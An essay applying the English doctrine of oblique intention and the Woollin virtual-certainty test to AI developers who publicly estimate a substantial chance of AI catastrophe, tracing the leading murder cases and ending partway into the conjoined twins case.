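# Oblique intention, virtual certainty and AI developers who expect catastrophe

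## The question and the legal terms it uses

Oblique intention is a doctrine of English criminal law. It allows a jury to find that a person intended a result they did not want, provided that the result was virtually certain to follow from their actions and that they knew this. Judges developed the doctrine in murder cases, but it also bears on the conduct of some people who continue to build advanced AI while saying publicly that it has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity.

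Suppose a developer leads or does the work of building the most advanced AI systems. She says there is a 25% chance that AI ends in catastrophe, meaning that most or all people die or that humanity permanently loses control to AI. She does not want that to happen, and she expects AI to go well, perhaps very well, if it doesn't. She keeps working on the next system. Does she intend the catastrophe, or does she only knowingly risk it?

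Her number is ordinary in her field. Estimates from named people in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a September 2026 news article, range from about 10% to 25%. People in AI call such a number a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. They often don't state the exact event, period or conditions. "Doom" is also a loose word, which Axios uses both for people using AI to make biological weapons and for AI systems that escape their makers' control.

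Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users want it to pursue. Much of the worry is about superintelligence that is poorly aligned. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they should expect to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die.

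English law is useful here because it has a worked-out answer to the question of when knowing that something will happen amounts to intending it, though most of the leading AI companies are American and an English court is unlikely to try anyone for causing a global catastrophe. According to *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, had been struggling with the mental element of murder since the early 1960s. *Woollin* was at least its fifth attempt. The resulting test has separate parts, so one can apply each part to a developer in turn.

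### Aiming, knowing and risking

Direct intention, the simplest of the legal terms, means acting in order to bring a result about. Someone who throws a stone at a window to break it directly intends to break it, even if the window is far away and they have poor aim. Textbooks differ slightly on whether the person must also expect to succeed. The short definition in Oxford University Press' *Answers to self-test questions* (2022) requires the person both to desire the result and to foresee that their actions will bring it about. The same publisher's *Guidance on answering questions in the book* discusses a man who acts for the purpose of killing a woman while thinking his plan unlikely to succeed, and treats his doubts as irrelevant. The second version fits the way people ordinarily talk about aims, since someone can aim at a result they think unlikely. A person who builds AI because they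 want it to replace humanity therefore has a direct intention, however likely they think success is.

The imagined developer does not aim at catastrophe, so if she intends it at all, she does so obliquely. The law attributes oblique intention to someone who did not aim at a result but foresaw it as a virtually certain effect of what they did. A result is virtually certain if it will happen unless something unforeseen intervenes.

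The best everyday example comes from Lord Bridge, who gave the leading speech when the House of Lords decided *R v Moloney* (1985). A man at London airport boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. Manchester is the last place he wants to be, and he boards only to escape people who are chasing him. He still intends to go to Manchester. The plane might develop engine trouble and land at Luton, but that possibility changes nothing, because arriving in Manchester is a "moral certainty". The lethal counterpart, in the Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025), is a person who pushes someone off a high cliff without intending, in the everyday sense, to kill them. (The Law Commission is the statutory body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales.)

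The Manchester flight shows that intention is distinct from motive and desire, which people easily confuse with it. The man's motive is to escape and he wants to be anywhere but Manchester, yet he still intends to go there. Under *Homicide*, the Crown Prosecution Service's charging guidance, prosecutors likewise need not prove a motive or that the suspect wished for death. A developer's sincere hope for a good outcome therefore does not settle whether he intends a bad one, just as the passenger's hope of landing in Luton does not stop him from intending to go to Manchester.

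Foresight is only a belief about what will or may follow from an action. It ranges from faint suspicion to near certainty, and most of it is innocent. Someone who lends a friend a book foresees that it may come back with coffee on it, but nobody would say that the lender intends the stain or was careless to lend the book.

A person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and take it when doing so is unreasonable in the circumstances they know of. In another of Lord Bridge's examples, a driver on a narrow country lane pulls out to overtake despite seeing a serious risk of hitting an oncoming cyclist. The Lords adopted this modern definition in a later arson case, *R v G*. The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports that they thought it neither moral nor just to convict people, especially children, for missing a danger that somebody else would have noticed.

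The developer has noticed the danger, since she has put a number on it. She is therefore reckless if running a 25% chance of catastrophe is unreasonable given what she knows, which is the other half of the definition. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept even a 10% chance of disaster from a plane or a drug. She may reply that the benefits are larger, or that others will build the same thing less carefully. Those replies matter much more to recklessness than to intention, which depends first on what she aimed at and what she took to be certain.

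### Murder and manslaughter

England and Wales have two general homicide offences, murder and manslaughter. A person commits murder by unlawfully killing someone while intending to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, which means really serious harm. The judge must pass a life sentence for murder. Manslaughter covers most other unlawful killings, and a life sentence for it is possible but not mandatory.

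The Law Commission lists four ways to commit manslaughter. In one of them the killer did have the intention that murder requires, but a partial defence such as diminished responsibility or loss of control reduces the offence. The other three involve no such intention:

- reckless manslaughter, where the killer knew that their conduct carried a risk of death or serious injury;
- gross negligence manslaughter, where the killer's conduct was exceptionally bad given the risk of death, whether or not they noticed that risk;
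- unlawful act manslaughter, where the killer was committing some other crime that carried a danger of harm.

Prosecutors seldom charge reckless manslaughter, because another kind of manslaughter usually fits, and some lawyers doubt that it exists as a separate category. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) doesn't include it in its list of types of manslaughter.

The victim dies in both murder and manslaughter, so the law has to distinguish them by how blameworthy the killer was. English law grades blame largely by state of mind, with intention the most serious, then recklessness, then negligence, which is why the line between the two offences follows the line between intention and recklessness. The grading affects both the sentence and the name of the offence. A murder conviction makes a life sentence mandatory, and "murderer" is about the most serious label the law can give someone. The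 Law Commission's *Homicide Offences*, a consultation summary of June 2026, uses the term "fair labelling" for the principle that an offence's name should reflect what the offender did wrong.

In *Woollin*, a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son against something hard, and the child died of a fractured skull. The prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted to cause serious injury. Near the end of the trial, the judge told the jury that they could find intention if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords quashed the conviction and substituted manslaughter because, Lord Steyn said, the phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, "and hence between murder and manslaughter".

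Lord Bridge used the example of the driver and the cyclist to warn what would follow if awareness of a serious risk were enough for murder. Many fatal road accidents would become murders, with compulsory life sentences, and the word "murder" would no longer single out the people it is meant for. Anyone who wants to lower the threshold to catch AI developers has to explain how the law would then treat the driver.

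An intention to kill does not perfectly separate murder from manslaughter. Someone who means to break a man's legs and kills him is guilty of murder, even if they never thought he might die. A deliberate killer may be guilty only of manslaughter if a partial defence succeeds. The Law Commission has provisionally proposed three tiers: first-degree murder for an intention to kill, second-degree murder for an intention to cause serious injury, and manslaughter. Killings with a partial defence would become second-degree murder. Reckless killing would remain manslaughter, so the important boundary for a developer would stay roughly where it is now. These proposals are not yet law. The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and the Law Commission's *Law of homicide* project page gives 2028 for the final report.

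Manslaughter is still a serious offence, and the Commission reports a substantial body of opinion that reckless killing is among the most serious kinds of killing. A developer who was reckless about the death of humanity, but did not intend it, would still bear serious blame.

### The argument and where it may fail

The public row over p(doom) in September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Gambling is a good word for recklessness: a gambler takes a chance on an outcome and hopes it falls the right way. The argument from oblique intention makes a heavier charge, and it goes like this:

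1. If a person foresees a result as a virtually certain effect of what they do, that can amount to intending it, even if they do not want it.
2. Some developers foresee catastrophe as a likely effect of building advanced AI.
3. They go on building it.
4. So they intend the catastrophe.

The argument's conclusion does not follow from its steps as they stand, and the argument may fail in at least four places. It is still somewhat persuasive, because the first step is roughly the law and the next two describe real people reasonably well, though it is debatable whether 25% counts as "likely".

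The legal rule concerns virtual certainty, but the developers' statements mostly concern much lower probabilities. Only a freak event could take the man on the Manchester plane to Luton, whereas the imagined developer thinks there is a three-in-four chance that catastrophe won't happen, and she can probably describe how it would be avoided. Lord Bridge read the earlier cases as requiring the foreseen probability to be "little short of overwhelming" before it would establish intent. Someone defending the argument could say that a risk adds up when it is taken repeatedly, or that catastrophe is virtually certain if the developer succeeds in building what she is trying to build. Either response might work, but each needs its own supporting argument.

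Murder requires a death, together with an intention to kill or to do really serious harm. The developer's term "catastrophe" is broader, because it also covers a loss of control that kills no one. A future in which AI systems run everything and people live on, healthy but powerless, might be terrible, but it would not be a homicide. If the developer splits her 25% evenly between mass death and a bloodless loss of control, her probability of mass death is 12.5%, which is even further from virtual certainty. The deaths in question have also not happened. Attempted murder does not require a death, but the CPS guidance notes that it does require an intention to kill. An intention to do really serious harm is not enough, so the required intention is harder to prove for attempted murder than for murder itself.

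A p(doom) normally covers catastrophe from any cause, but the legal test concerns the effects of the defendant's own act. That act must be a substantial cause of the death, though it need not be the only or the main one. The developer's 25% may include futures in which a rival company's system does the damage, or a terrorist misuses a model she never worked on. Someone with no part in building AI could hold the same p(doom) without intending the end of humanity. The relevant probability for the developer is the part of the 25% in which her own work is a substantial cause of the deaths, and the figure she gives in interviews does not separate that out.

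The first step of the argument uses the word "can", but the conclusion omits it. Under the present law, as the Law Commission describes it, a jury that finds the result was virtually certain, and that the defendant knew it, may find that the defendant intended the result, but does not have to. Even if a developer were sure that her next system would kill everyone, and were right, a jury would still have to decide whether she intended those deaths.

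## How English courts settled on virtual certainty

English judges took 38 years and six cases to settle on virtual certainty. In each case someone had died, and the killer's purpose was either in doubt or clearly not to kill. Over those years the judges changed how likely the killer had to think death or serious injury was before a jury could treat it as intended. A developer who puts the chance of killing everyone at 60% might have met the 1974 standard, but she falls well short of today's.

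### Smith and the reasonable man

On 2 March 1960 Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich, in London, with stolen scaffolding clips in the back of his car. Leslie Meehan, a police officer who knew him, told him to pull over. Smith began to do so, then accelerated. Meehan clung to the car for about 130 yards as it zigzagged up the road. His body hit three oncoming cars before he fell under a fourth and died of his injuries. Smith came back to the scene and, according to another officer, said "I only wanted to shake him off", though Smith denied saying it.

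Killing a police officer on duty was capital murder, punishable by death. The trial judge told the jury to convict if Smith "must as a reasonable man have contemplated" that serious harm was likely, and they did. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced the conviction to manslaughter and sentenced him to ten years in prison, holding that the jury should have asked what Smith himself realised in the ten seconds or so that mattered.

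In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960, usually cited as 1961), five judges in the House of Lords unanimously restored Smith's murder conviction. Viscount Kilmuir, the Lord Chancellor, said that once the jury were satisfied that the act was unlawful, voluntary and aimed at someone, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated". The test was whether an ordinary, responsible person would have foreseen serious harm as the natural and probable result.

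The required likelihood was also low. The Court of Criminal Appeal had held that a jury could safely presume intention if harm was certain to follow, but that if harm was only likely, they had to consider whether this particular defendant had really intended it. Kilmuir found "no warrant for such a distinction", although English law now uses a similar one, and asked only whether there was a "real probability" of serious injury.

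The decision was unpopular. That November the Home Secretary told Parliament that he had no plans to change the law (Hansard, 1960). Two months later another MP asked for an inquiry, citing "public concern" (Hansard, 1961). Parliament reversed *Smith* in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Under that section, a jury need not conclude that someone intended or foresaw a result just because it was a natural and probable consequence of their actions. The jury must decide from all the evidence whether the person did intend or foresee it.

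Section 8 makes a large difference to a developer who sincerely believes that AI is safe. Under *Smith*, a jury could have ignored that belief if an ordinary person would have expected deaths, but now the jury has to decide what she actually believed. The section makes less difference to a developer who has published a p(doom), since she has already stated roughly what she foresees. Section 8 set no minimum level of foresight, and the courts spent the next three decades trying to set one.

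### Hyam and its three thresholds

Mrs Hyam feared that her former lover was about to marry a Mrs Booth. One night she made sure he was somewhere else, went to Mrs Booth's house and set fire to it with petrol, taking care not to wake anybody. Mrs Booth and one of her children escaped, but the other two died. Mrs Hyam said she had only wanted to frighten Mrs Booth.

The trial judge directed the jury in writing that if Mrs Hyam knew it was "highly probable" that the fire would cause death or serious bodily harm, the prosecution had established the necessary intent, whatever her motive. The jury convicted her of murder. The House of Lords upheld the conviction by three to two in 1974, in a decision cited as *R v Hyam* (1975).

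The three judges in the majority gave different reasons. Viscount Dilhorne thought it enough that the defendant knew death or serious harm was highly probable. Lord Hailsham thought it enough that the defendant knew of a "serious risk" and deliberately exposed a potential victim to it, as long as the act was aimed at someone and there was no lawful excuse. Lord Cross voted to uphold the conviction but declined to choose between his colleagues on the main dispute. When the House of Lords decided *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), Lord Steyn summarised Lord Cross's view as a test of plain probability, and said the earlier decision had left the law of murder "in a state of disarray".

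The two dissenters disagreed on a different point, because they thought that intending a serious injury should make someone a murderer only if the injury was likely to kill. They were no stricter than the majority about foresight. Lord Diplock saw no legal difference between wanting an evil consequence and acting while "knowing full well that it is likely". None of the five judges required foresight of anything close to certainty.

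*Hyam* is therefore the best precedent for someone who wants to say that AI developers intend catastrophe. Lord Hailsham's version might even cover the developer who sees a 25% chance of killing everyone, because that is a serious risk by any ordinary standard. She could answer that building an AI system is not aimed at anyone in the way that setting fire to a rival's house is, and she might claim a lawful excuse. Lord Kilbrandon, the other dissenter, would also have required the killer to be indifferent to whether death followed, and the developer badly wants to avoid it. These answers rely on conditions other than probability, so her 25% estimate would no longer be her main defence.

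### Moloney and Hancock

The next defendant, Alistair Moloney, was a 22-year-old soldier on leave. After a family party he stayed up drinking with his stepfather, whom he loved. They argued about whether Moloney should leave the army, and then about which of them could load a shotgun faster. Moloney won, and by his account his stepfather then dared him to pull the trigger. Moloney fired from about six feet away and killed him, but told the police, "I didn't aim the gun."

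The judge took his direction to the jury from *Archbold*, the standard handbook for criminal courts. He told them that, in law, a man intends a result when he foresees that it will probably happen, whether or not he desires it. The jury asked for clarification of intent after four hours, and convicted Moloney of murder a little over an hour later. In 1985 the House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Bridge thought that probability was a distraction on these facts, because Moloney plainly intended to kill his stepfather if he realised that the gun was pointing at his head, and foresaw nothing if he was drunk and this never occurred to him.

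Lord Bridge went on to reject the *Archbold* definition for other cases too. He held that foresight of a probable result was not enough, since the probability had to be "little short of overwhelming", and that even then foresight was only evidence of intention, not an alternative to it. One of his reasons was that nobody can precisely define degrees of probability across all the situations in which people act, so it would be irrational for the law to set the threshold for murder at a particular degree. Developers who publish percentages give courts an unusually precise figure, but Lord Bridge's problem remains because English judges have never said which percentage their words correspond to.

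Lord Bridge proposed two questions for the rare jury that needed help with foresight: was death or really serious injury a natural consequence of what the defendant did, and did the defendant foresee it as a natural consequence? If the answer to both was yes, the jury could properly infer intention. By "natural" he meant that the consequence would follow in the ordinary course of events unless something unexpected prevented it, which is already close to virtual certainty. But the questions did not include that explanation, and most people use the word more loosely. For example, they might call a cold a natural consequence of sitting in a crowded train, even though most such journeys don't lead to one.

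Lord Bridge's two questions failed within a year. Early on 30 November 1984, during the miners' strike, a taxi was taking a working miner along a Welsh main road under police escort. Two strikers, Reginald Hancock and Russell Shankland, pushed a concrete block and a concrete post off a bridge over the road. The block hit the taxi's windscreen and killed the driver, David Wilkie. The men said they had thought the block was over the middle lane while the taxi was in the nearside lane, and that they meant only to block the road or frighten the miner. The judge put Lord Bridge's questions to the jury, which convicted both men of murder by ten to two. The Court of Appeal substituted manslaughter, and the prosecution appealed.

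In *Regina v Hancock and Shankland* (1986), Lord Scarman dismissed the appeal in the House of Lords and called the *Moloney* guidelines "unsafe and misleading" because they left out probability. He said juries should be told that the more probable a result was, the more likely it is that the defendant foresaw it and, if he did, that he also intended it. He did not set a minimum probability, and he treated probability, "however high", as only one factor to weigh with the rest of the evidence.

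This makes good sense when the dispute is about whether the defendant is lying. If a man drops concrete directly onto a car and says he only wanted to scare the driver, the near certainty of hitting it is a reason to disbelieve him. The approach works less well when nobody doubts that a developer wants to avoid catastrophe. Raising her estimate of the risk from 25% to 60% makes her conduct look much worse, but it is weak evidence that she secretly wants people to die. Lord Scarman's approach also gave trial judges too little guidance. As Lord Steyn later pointed out, a sensible jury might ask whether foresight of a probable death was enough, or whether death had to be highly probable, and the judge had no answer to give under *Hancock*.

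### Nedrick and Woollin

Ransford Nedrick had a grudge against Viola Foreshaw. In July 1984 he poured paraffin through her letter box and onto the front door and set it alight. Her 12-year-old son Lloyd died. At trial Nedrick denied starting the fire, but he had told the police that he did it "just to wake her up and frighten her". The judge directed the jury that he was guilty of murder if he knew it was highly probable that somebody inside would suffer serious injury, even if he did not want that. The jury convicted him by a majority.

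In *Regina v Ransford Delroy Nedrick* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that this direction was "plainly wrong" after *Moloney* and *Hancock*. It substituted a manslaughter conviction and a sentence of fifteen years.

Mrs Hyam had set a very similar fire and gave much the same reason for it, and her jury had also been told that knowing injury was highly probable was enough for intent. Her murder conviction stood while Nedrick's did not, which illustrates the change in the law fairly well. By 1986 a judge could no longer tell a jury that foreseeing a highly probable injury amounted to intending it. The comparison is imperfect because Lord Bridge believed that any reasonable jury would have convicted Mrs Hyam even without an explanation of intent.

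Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, wanted to give trial judges a direction they could read out to juries. His model direction in *Nedrick* set virtual certainty as the minimum for inferring intention. He added that where someone realises that death or serious harm is "for all practical purposes inevitable", the inference that he intended it may be irresistible, however little he wished for it.

The judge in *Woollin* began by following Lord Lane. He told the jury that they could not infer intention unless they were sure that serious harm was a virtual certainty when the father threw the baby, and that the father appreciated this. After an overnight adjournment, the judge spoke of a "substantial risk" instead.

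The prosecution accepted that a substantial risk covers more than a virtual certainty. A jury following the second version could therefore have convicted a man of murder when he was only reckless, because he realised that he might well injure the child but thought that he probably wouldn't. Nobody could tell which version the jurors had used. Lord Steyn asked how a jury was supposed to choose between a correct direction and an incorrect one, and said that a judge who corrects a misdirection must do it "in the plainest terms". The Court of Appeal had believed that the verdict would have been the same either way, but Lord Steyn was less confident. There was no suggestion that the father had otherwise ill-treated the child, and Lord Steyn did not think that murder was an open-and-shut case, so the conviction was unsafe.

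The Court of Appeal had tried to save the conviction on another ground. It held that a judge had to speak of virtual certainty only when the sole evidence of intention was the defendant's actions and their consequences. The House of Lords rejected this too. Jurors might disbelieve the additional evidence, so a judge would have to give them different tests depending on what they accepted, and Lord Steyn saw no principle behind the distinction. This matters for developers because there is a lot of other evidence about their states of mind, such as interviews and essays. Under the Court of Appeal's rule, that evidence might have allowed a judge to offer the jury a looser phrase such as "substantial risk".

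Lord Steyn's reasons for thinking that virtual certainty was "pitched at the right level" are mostly practical. The test was simple and clear, it followed from *Moloney*, and it had apparently caused no practical difficulties in twelve years. Leading academics had broadly welcomed it, and the Law Commission's draft criminal code had used a very similar test, which required awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In criticising the trial judge, Lord Steyn also gave a reason of principle, which was that a lower threshold would include people who were merely reckless. He accepted that virtual certainty might exclude some terrorist killings from murder, but thought that manslaughter could deal with them.

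These are good reasons for a rule that juries must apply, but they don't prove that foresight of anything less than virtual certainty cannot count as intention. The prosecution never argued that the test was too narrow on policy grounds, so the Lords did not have to answer the best case for a lower threshold. Lord Steyn also said that "intent" need not mean precisely the same thing throughout the criminal law. *Woollin* is therefore strong authority on murder, but weaker authority on intention in general.

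### The direction and its parts

Most murder juries never hear the *Woollin* direction. The judge asks them only whether the defendant intended to kill or to do serious bodily harm. The Court of Appeal (2004) explained that the direction helps the prosecution in the rare case where the defendant had no such purpose.

The Lords made one change to Lord Lane's wording, replacing "infer" with "find". They also advised judges to drop two preliminary questions that he had suggested, about how probable the result was and whether the defendant foresaw it. In the amended version, jurors are "not entitled to find the necessary intention" unless they feel sure of all the following (lawyers still dispute how much freedom "entitled to find" leaves them):

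- Death or serious bodily harm was in fact "a virtual certainty". The victim's death does not prove this by itself. Wilkie died, but a block dropped from a bridge at a moving car can easily miss.
- It was virtually certain "barring some unforeseen intervention". Hardly anything is absolutely certain, so a freak rescue does not matter. A way out that people can see in advance is much harder to ignore.
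- It was virtually certain "as a result of the defendant's actions". Knowing that somebody else is about to kill people is not enough.
- The defendant "appreciated that such was the case". The question is what this person realised, as section 8 requires, and a reasonable person's view is at most evidence of that.

The test has an objective limb, that the result was in fact virtually certain, and a subjective limb, that the defendant appreciated this. The prosecution has to prove both. Suppose a developer is convinced that her next system will kill everyone, but the danger is in fact moderate. If the system then does kill people, she had the state of mind that the subjective limb describes, but the objective limb is not satisfied. If the system was bound to kill people and she thought it was safe, only the objective limb is satisfied.

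The virtual certainty in the test is separate from the standard of proof in a criminal trial, which requires jurors to be sure. Jurors could be sure that a developer foresaw a 25% chance of killing everyone, because they had read it in her own essay, but foresight of a 25% chance falls far short of what the direction requires.

### Three developers under the historical tests

Suppose three developers put the chance that their own next system will kill people at 25%, 60% and 99% respectively. Suppose also that the deaths follow, and that the prosecution can prove everything else needed for murder, including that the act was unlawful and, where a test requires it, aimed at someone. The only remaining question is whether each developer foresaw death as likely enough. The answers in the table are interpretations of the judges' words, since the judges gave no percentages.

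The developer at 60% shows the change most clearly. In ordinary English, "probable" means more likely than not, so under *Hyam* she would have met the plain probability test as well as Lord Hailsham's. A jury might even have agreed that 60% was "highly probable", though it seems too low for that phrase. At 90%, she would have met all three thresholds. Under *Woollin* the 60% developer fails, because she foresees a two-in-five chance that nobody dies, which is too likely to count as a freak intervention. Even at 90%, she would foresee a one-in-ten chance of a good outcome.

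Only the developer at 99% faces much legal risk under the present test. Her case would depend partly on why she leaves a 1% chance of survival. If she only thinks that something inexplicable might save everyone, that chance resembles the passenger's chance of landing at Luton. If she is relying on a specific safety measure that she expects to work one time in a hundred, she has a better argument that death was not virtually certain.

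| Test | Foresees death at 25% | Foresees death at 60% | Foresees death at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smith*: an ordinary person would foresee a real probability of serious harm | Arguable; her own figure does not decide it | Yes, if an ordinary person would see the danger | Yes, if an ordinary person would see the danger |
| *Hyam*, Lord Hailsham: knows of a serious risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Hyam*, plain probability | No | Yes | Yes |
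| *Hyam*, Viscount Dilhorne: knows it is highly probable | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| *Moloney*: likelihood little short of overwhelming | No | No | Probably |
| *Hancock*: no fixed level | Weak evidence of intention | Somewhat stronger evidence | Very strong evidence |
| *Nedrick* and *Woollin*: virtual certainty | No | No | Arguable, and only if death was also virtually certain in fact |

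## What a jury may conclude once virtual certainty is proved

Suppose the prosecution proves both limbs of the *Woollin* test, that death was virtually certain and that the defendant knew it. Lawyers disagree about what the jury has found. On the definition reading, it has found intention, because foreseeing a result as virtually certain is one way of intending it. On the evidence reading, it has only strong evidence of intention and may still decide that the defendant didn't intend the result. The disagreement rarely changes a verdict, but it could when the defendant had a good reason for acting, and a developer who is certain of catastrophe will probably claim she had one.

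### Lord Steyn's two answers

Lord Steyn's speech in the House of Lords supports both readings. Describing the effect of Lord Lane's model direction, he said that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". Elsewhere he said that the direction described the state of mind that "is sufficient for murder" when the defendant had no purpose to kill or seriously injure. If foresight is sufficient, the jury needs nothing more. He also replaced "infer" with "find", which points the same way. People infer one fact from another, so a jury told to infer intention from foresight would naturally take them to be separate things. "Find" suggests this less strongly.

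But under the direction, jurors are still "not entitled to find" intention unless both limbs are satisfied. J.C. Smith (2000), in *A Comment on Moor's Case*, quotes Peter Mirfield's observation that someone who is entitled to make a finding only under certain conditions is also entitled not to make it when those conditions are met. On that reading, jurors may decline to find intention even when both limbs are satisfied. Lord Steyn also said that Lord Lane's remark about an "irresistible" inference was not part of the model direction, so a judge who follows the model need not mention it to the jury.

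The older cases don't settle the matter. In *Woollin*, a commentary on the decision, Hall takes *Moloney* to have made foresight only evidence of intention, except where the defendant foresaw the result as a "moral certainty". Lord Bridge classed such a result as intended, as in his example of the passenger on the Manchester plane. If Hall is right, foresight very close to virtual certainty was already a form of intention, not just evidence of it. Hall accuses Lord Steyn of rewriting several earlier decisions for the sake of consistency, but allows that he may have put the law on a firmer basis.

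### Matthews and Alleyne

In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal had to choose between the readings. The defendants had thrown Jonathan Coles, an 18-year-old student who could not swim, off a bridge into a river, and he drowned. The trial judge told the jurors that an intention to kill was proved if they were sure that the defendants had acted in order to kill him. The judge said it was also proved if they were sure that his death was virtually certain unless somebody tried to save him, and that the defendants knew this and had no intention of saving him.

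The Court of Appeal held that this went too far. The judge should have told the jurors that they could not find intention unless they were sure of those things, and then left the finding to them. Instead he had turned a rule of evidence, about what a jury may use to prove a fact, into a rule of substantive law, about what the fact consists of. In the court's view, *Woollin* had not yet made foresight of virtual certainty part of the definition of intention.

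The court still upheld the convictions. Once the jurors were sure that the defendants knew Coles would almost certainly drown and did not plan to rescue him, the court could not see how the jury could have failed to find an intention to kill. It added that at this level of foresight there was "very little to choose" between a rule of evidence and a rule of substance.

That is fair on the facts, since the defendants had no purpose a jury might sympathise with. It would be stranger to say it about a surgeon, who might have one. The case therefore establishes that jurors have a choice but gives no example of a defendant who should benefit from it.

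The evidence reading is nonetheless the better statement of the present law. The Law Commission's 2025 call for evidence describes a finding of oblique intention as "open to the jury" and cites *Matthews* for the point that a judge must not make it compulsory. The UK Supreme Court held something similar about accomplices in *R v Jogee* (2016): foreseeing someone else's crime can be evidence of intending it but is not the same as intending it. *Jogee* is weaker support than it looks, because it mostly concerned people who foresaw a crime as possible, which is far short of virtual certainty. It also set no minimum level of foresight, and David Ormerod and Karl Laird, criminal lawyers whom the Commission cites, worry that juries may therefore infer an accomplice's intention from some "middling" degree of it. *Woollin* prevents that for the person who does the killing by requiring virtual certainty.

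### What else is there to find?

The evidence reading is awkward because evidence normally supports some further fact, as a fingerprint on a window suggests that someone touched it. In *Woollin*, the prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted to injure his son seriously. If jurors in such a case are sure that the defendant knew serious injury was virtually certain, they know both what he wanted and what he expected, and it is hard to say what further fact about his mind they are supposed to find.

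Alan Norrie argues in "After Woollin" (1999), roughly, that a jury that finds foresight of virtual certainty should then ask whether the defendant was wicked enough for the law to attribute an intention to him. As J.C. Smith explains the argument, a test of foresight alone catches too many people, because it does not track the "moral malevolence" of what they did. Smith points out that juries already do something similar in gross negligence manslaughter, where they decide whether the defendant's conduct was bad enough to count as the offence. Jeremy Horder, who was the Law Commissioner for criminal law during the 2006 review of homicide, had argued in the 1990s for letting juries make this kind of moral judgment.

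Smith replies that if moral judgment can save people in hard cases of oblique intention, it should also be able to save people who kill on purpose. A man who smothers his dying wife because she begs him to directly intends to kill her, and his may be the hardest case. Norrie's approach would not help him, though it might save a doctor who gives a similar patient an injection for pain, knowing that it will kill her. One could answer that oblique intention stretches the ordinary meaning of "intention", so juries should have more freedom there than in cases of direct intention. This explains the limit on their freedom but doesn't help the husband. The Law Commission's 2026 consultation summary provisionally rejects a separate offence for mercy killings because they involve an intention to kill, and leaves a possible special defence for later.

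Verdicts may also be inconsistent, because two juries could hear the same evidence, agree on what the defendant knew, and reach different verdicts without explaining why. Smith had long hoped that a jury would ask "some unfortunate judge" what to do with its entitlement, but knew of no reported case in which one had. Nobody is allowed to find out what jurors do, but Smith guesses that a sensible foreman asks the others whether they are all sure that the defendant deserves a murder conviction.

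That is an alarming amount of discretion for an offence with a mandatory life sentence. The best argument for it is that murder has so few defences. Duress, for example, is no defence to murder, even for someone who killed because of a threat to his own life. If the defences were wider, judges could explain openly when a good reason excuses a killing, and juries would have less need to show sympathy by declining to find intention.

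### Doctors and a wartime broadcaster

Judges have often dealt with defendants who foresaw a bad result but acted for a good reason, and they have usually tried to avoid saying that those defendants intended the result.

In 1957 Dr John Bodkin Adams stood trial for murdering an elderly patient with painkilling drugs. Mr Justice Devlin told the jury that a doctor may do what is proper and necessary to relieve pain, even if this incidentally shortens life. He added that "no people of common sense" would say a doctor caused a death because it came at eleven o'clock instead of twelve, or on Monday instead of Tuesday. The jury acquitted Adams. Smith is unconvinced by the point about causation, since English law normally treats any acceleration of death as causing it. If the law would call the same act killing when a layman did it, the difference would have to lie in what doctors are permitted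 to do.

At the 1999 trial of another doctor, David Moor, the judge told the jury that Moor was not guilty of murder if his purpose was to give what he believed was proper pain treatment. He also told them that Moor intended to kill only if killing was his purpose. Smith thinks the first instruction created a special defence for doctors, and that the second was wrong after *Woollin*, because a jury may find intention without purpose. The jury acquitted Moor. Smith suggests that a proper *Woollin* direction might have led to a conviction, though the jurors might equally have used their freedom to acquit him anyway.

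By contrast, a jury convicted Dr Nigel Cox of attempted murder. His patient, a 70-year-old woman, was in great pain that drugs no longer relieved, and he gave her potassium chloride, which stopped her heart. An expert witness later told a General Medical Council hearing that a large dose of sedative, enough to put her into a coma, would have been lawful. The effect on the patient would have been much the same, but Cox could then have said truthfully that his purpose was to prevent pain. Purpose and accepted medical practice therefore separate Cox from Moor, and foresight explains very little of the difference.

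Two other cases extend this reasoning beyond murder. In *Gillick* (1985), the House of Lords considered whether a doctor who gives contraceptives to a girl under 16 is helping a man to commit a sexual offence against her. The doctor may well foresee that the treatment will make the offence easier, but the Lords held that a doctor who makes an honest clinical judgment about her interests does not have a guilty mind. Elliott's list of leading cases, *Criminal Law* (2022), classes the decision as "concealed" necessity. The label implies that the doctor's real defence was justification, which the judges expressed as a lack of intention.

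*R v Steane* (1947) concerned a British film actor who was living in Germany when the war began. He broadcast for the Nazis after they beat him and threatened his family, and an English jury convicted him of doing acts likely to assist the enemy with intent to assist the enemy. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction because he might have acted only to keep his wife and children out of a concentration camp. The decision is hard to reconcile with the definition reading if Steane knew his broadcasts would help Germany. Duress could also explain the result, since it would have let the court accept that he intended to help the enemy and still excuse him.

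*Gillick* and *Steane* are not murder cases, and Lord Steyn left open whether intention means the same thing throughout the criminal law. They still help show two ways a good purpose might affect liability. It might remove intention, in which case the defendant need only show that he genuinely had that purpose, or it might justify what he intended, in which case a court must also ask whether the purpose was worth the harm.

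### The conjoined twins

In *Re A*, decided in September 2000 but usually cited as a 2001 case, the Court of Appeal (2000) faced this problem before anyone's guilt was in question. Jodie and Mary, as the court called them, were twin girls joined at the pelvis, and Mary survived only because Jodie's heart pumped blood for both. According to University Hospital Southampton's *Separating conjoined twins*, surgeons expected Mary to die within three to six months if nobody operated, and Jodie to die within hours of her. If they operated, Jodie could live a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes after they cut the shared artery. The parents opposed the operation. The hospital asked for a declaration that it would be lawful, so the judges had to decide whether the surgeons would be murdering Mary.

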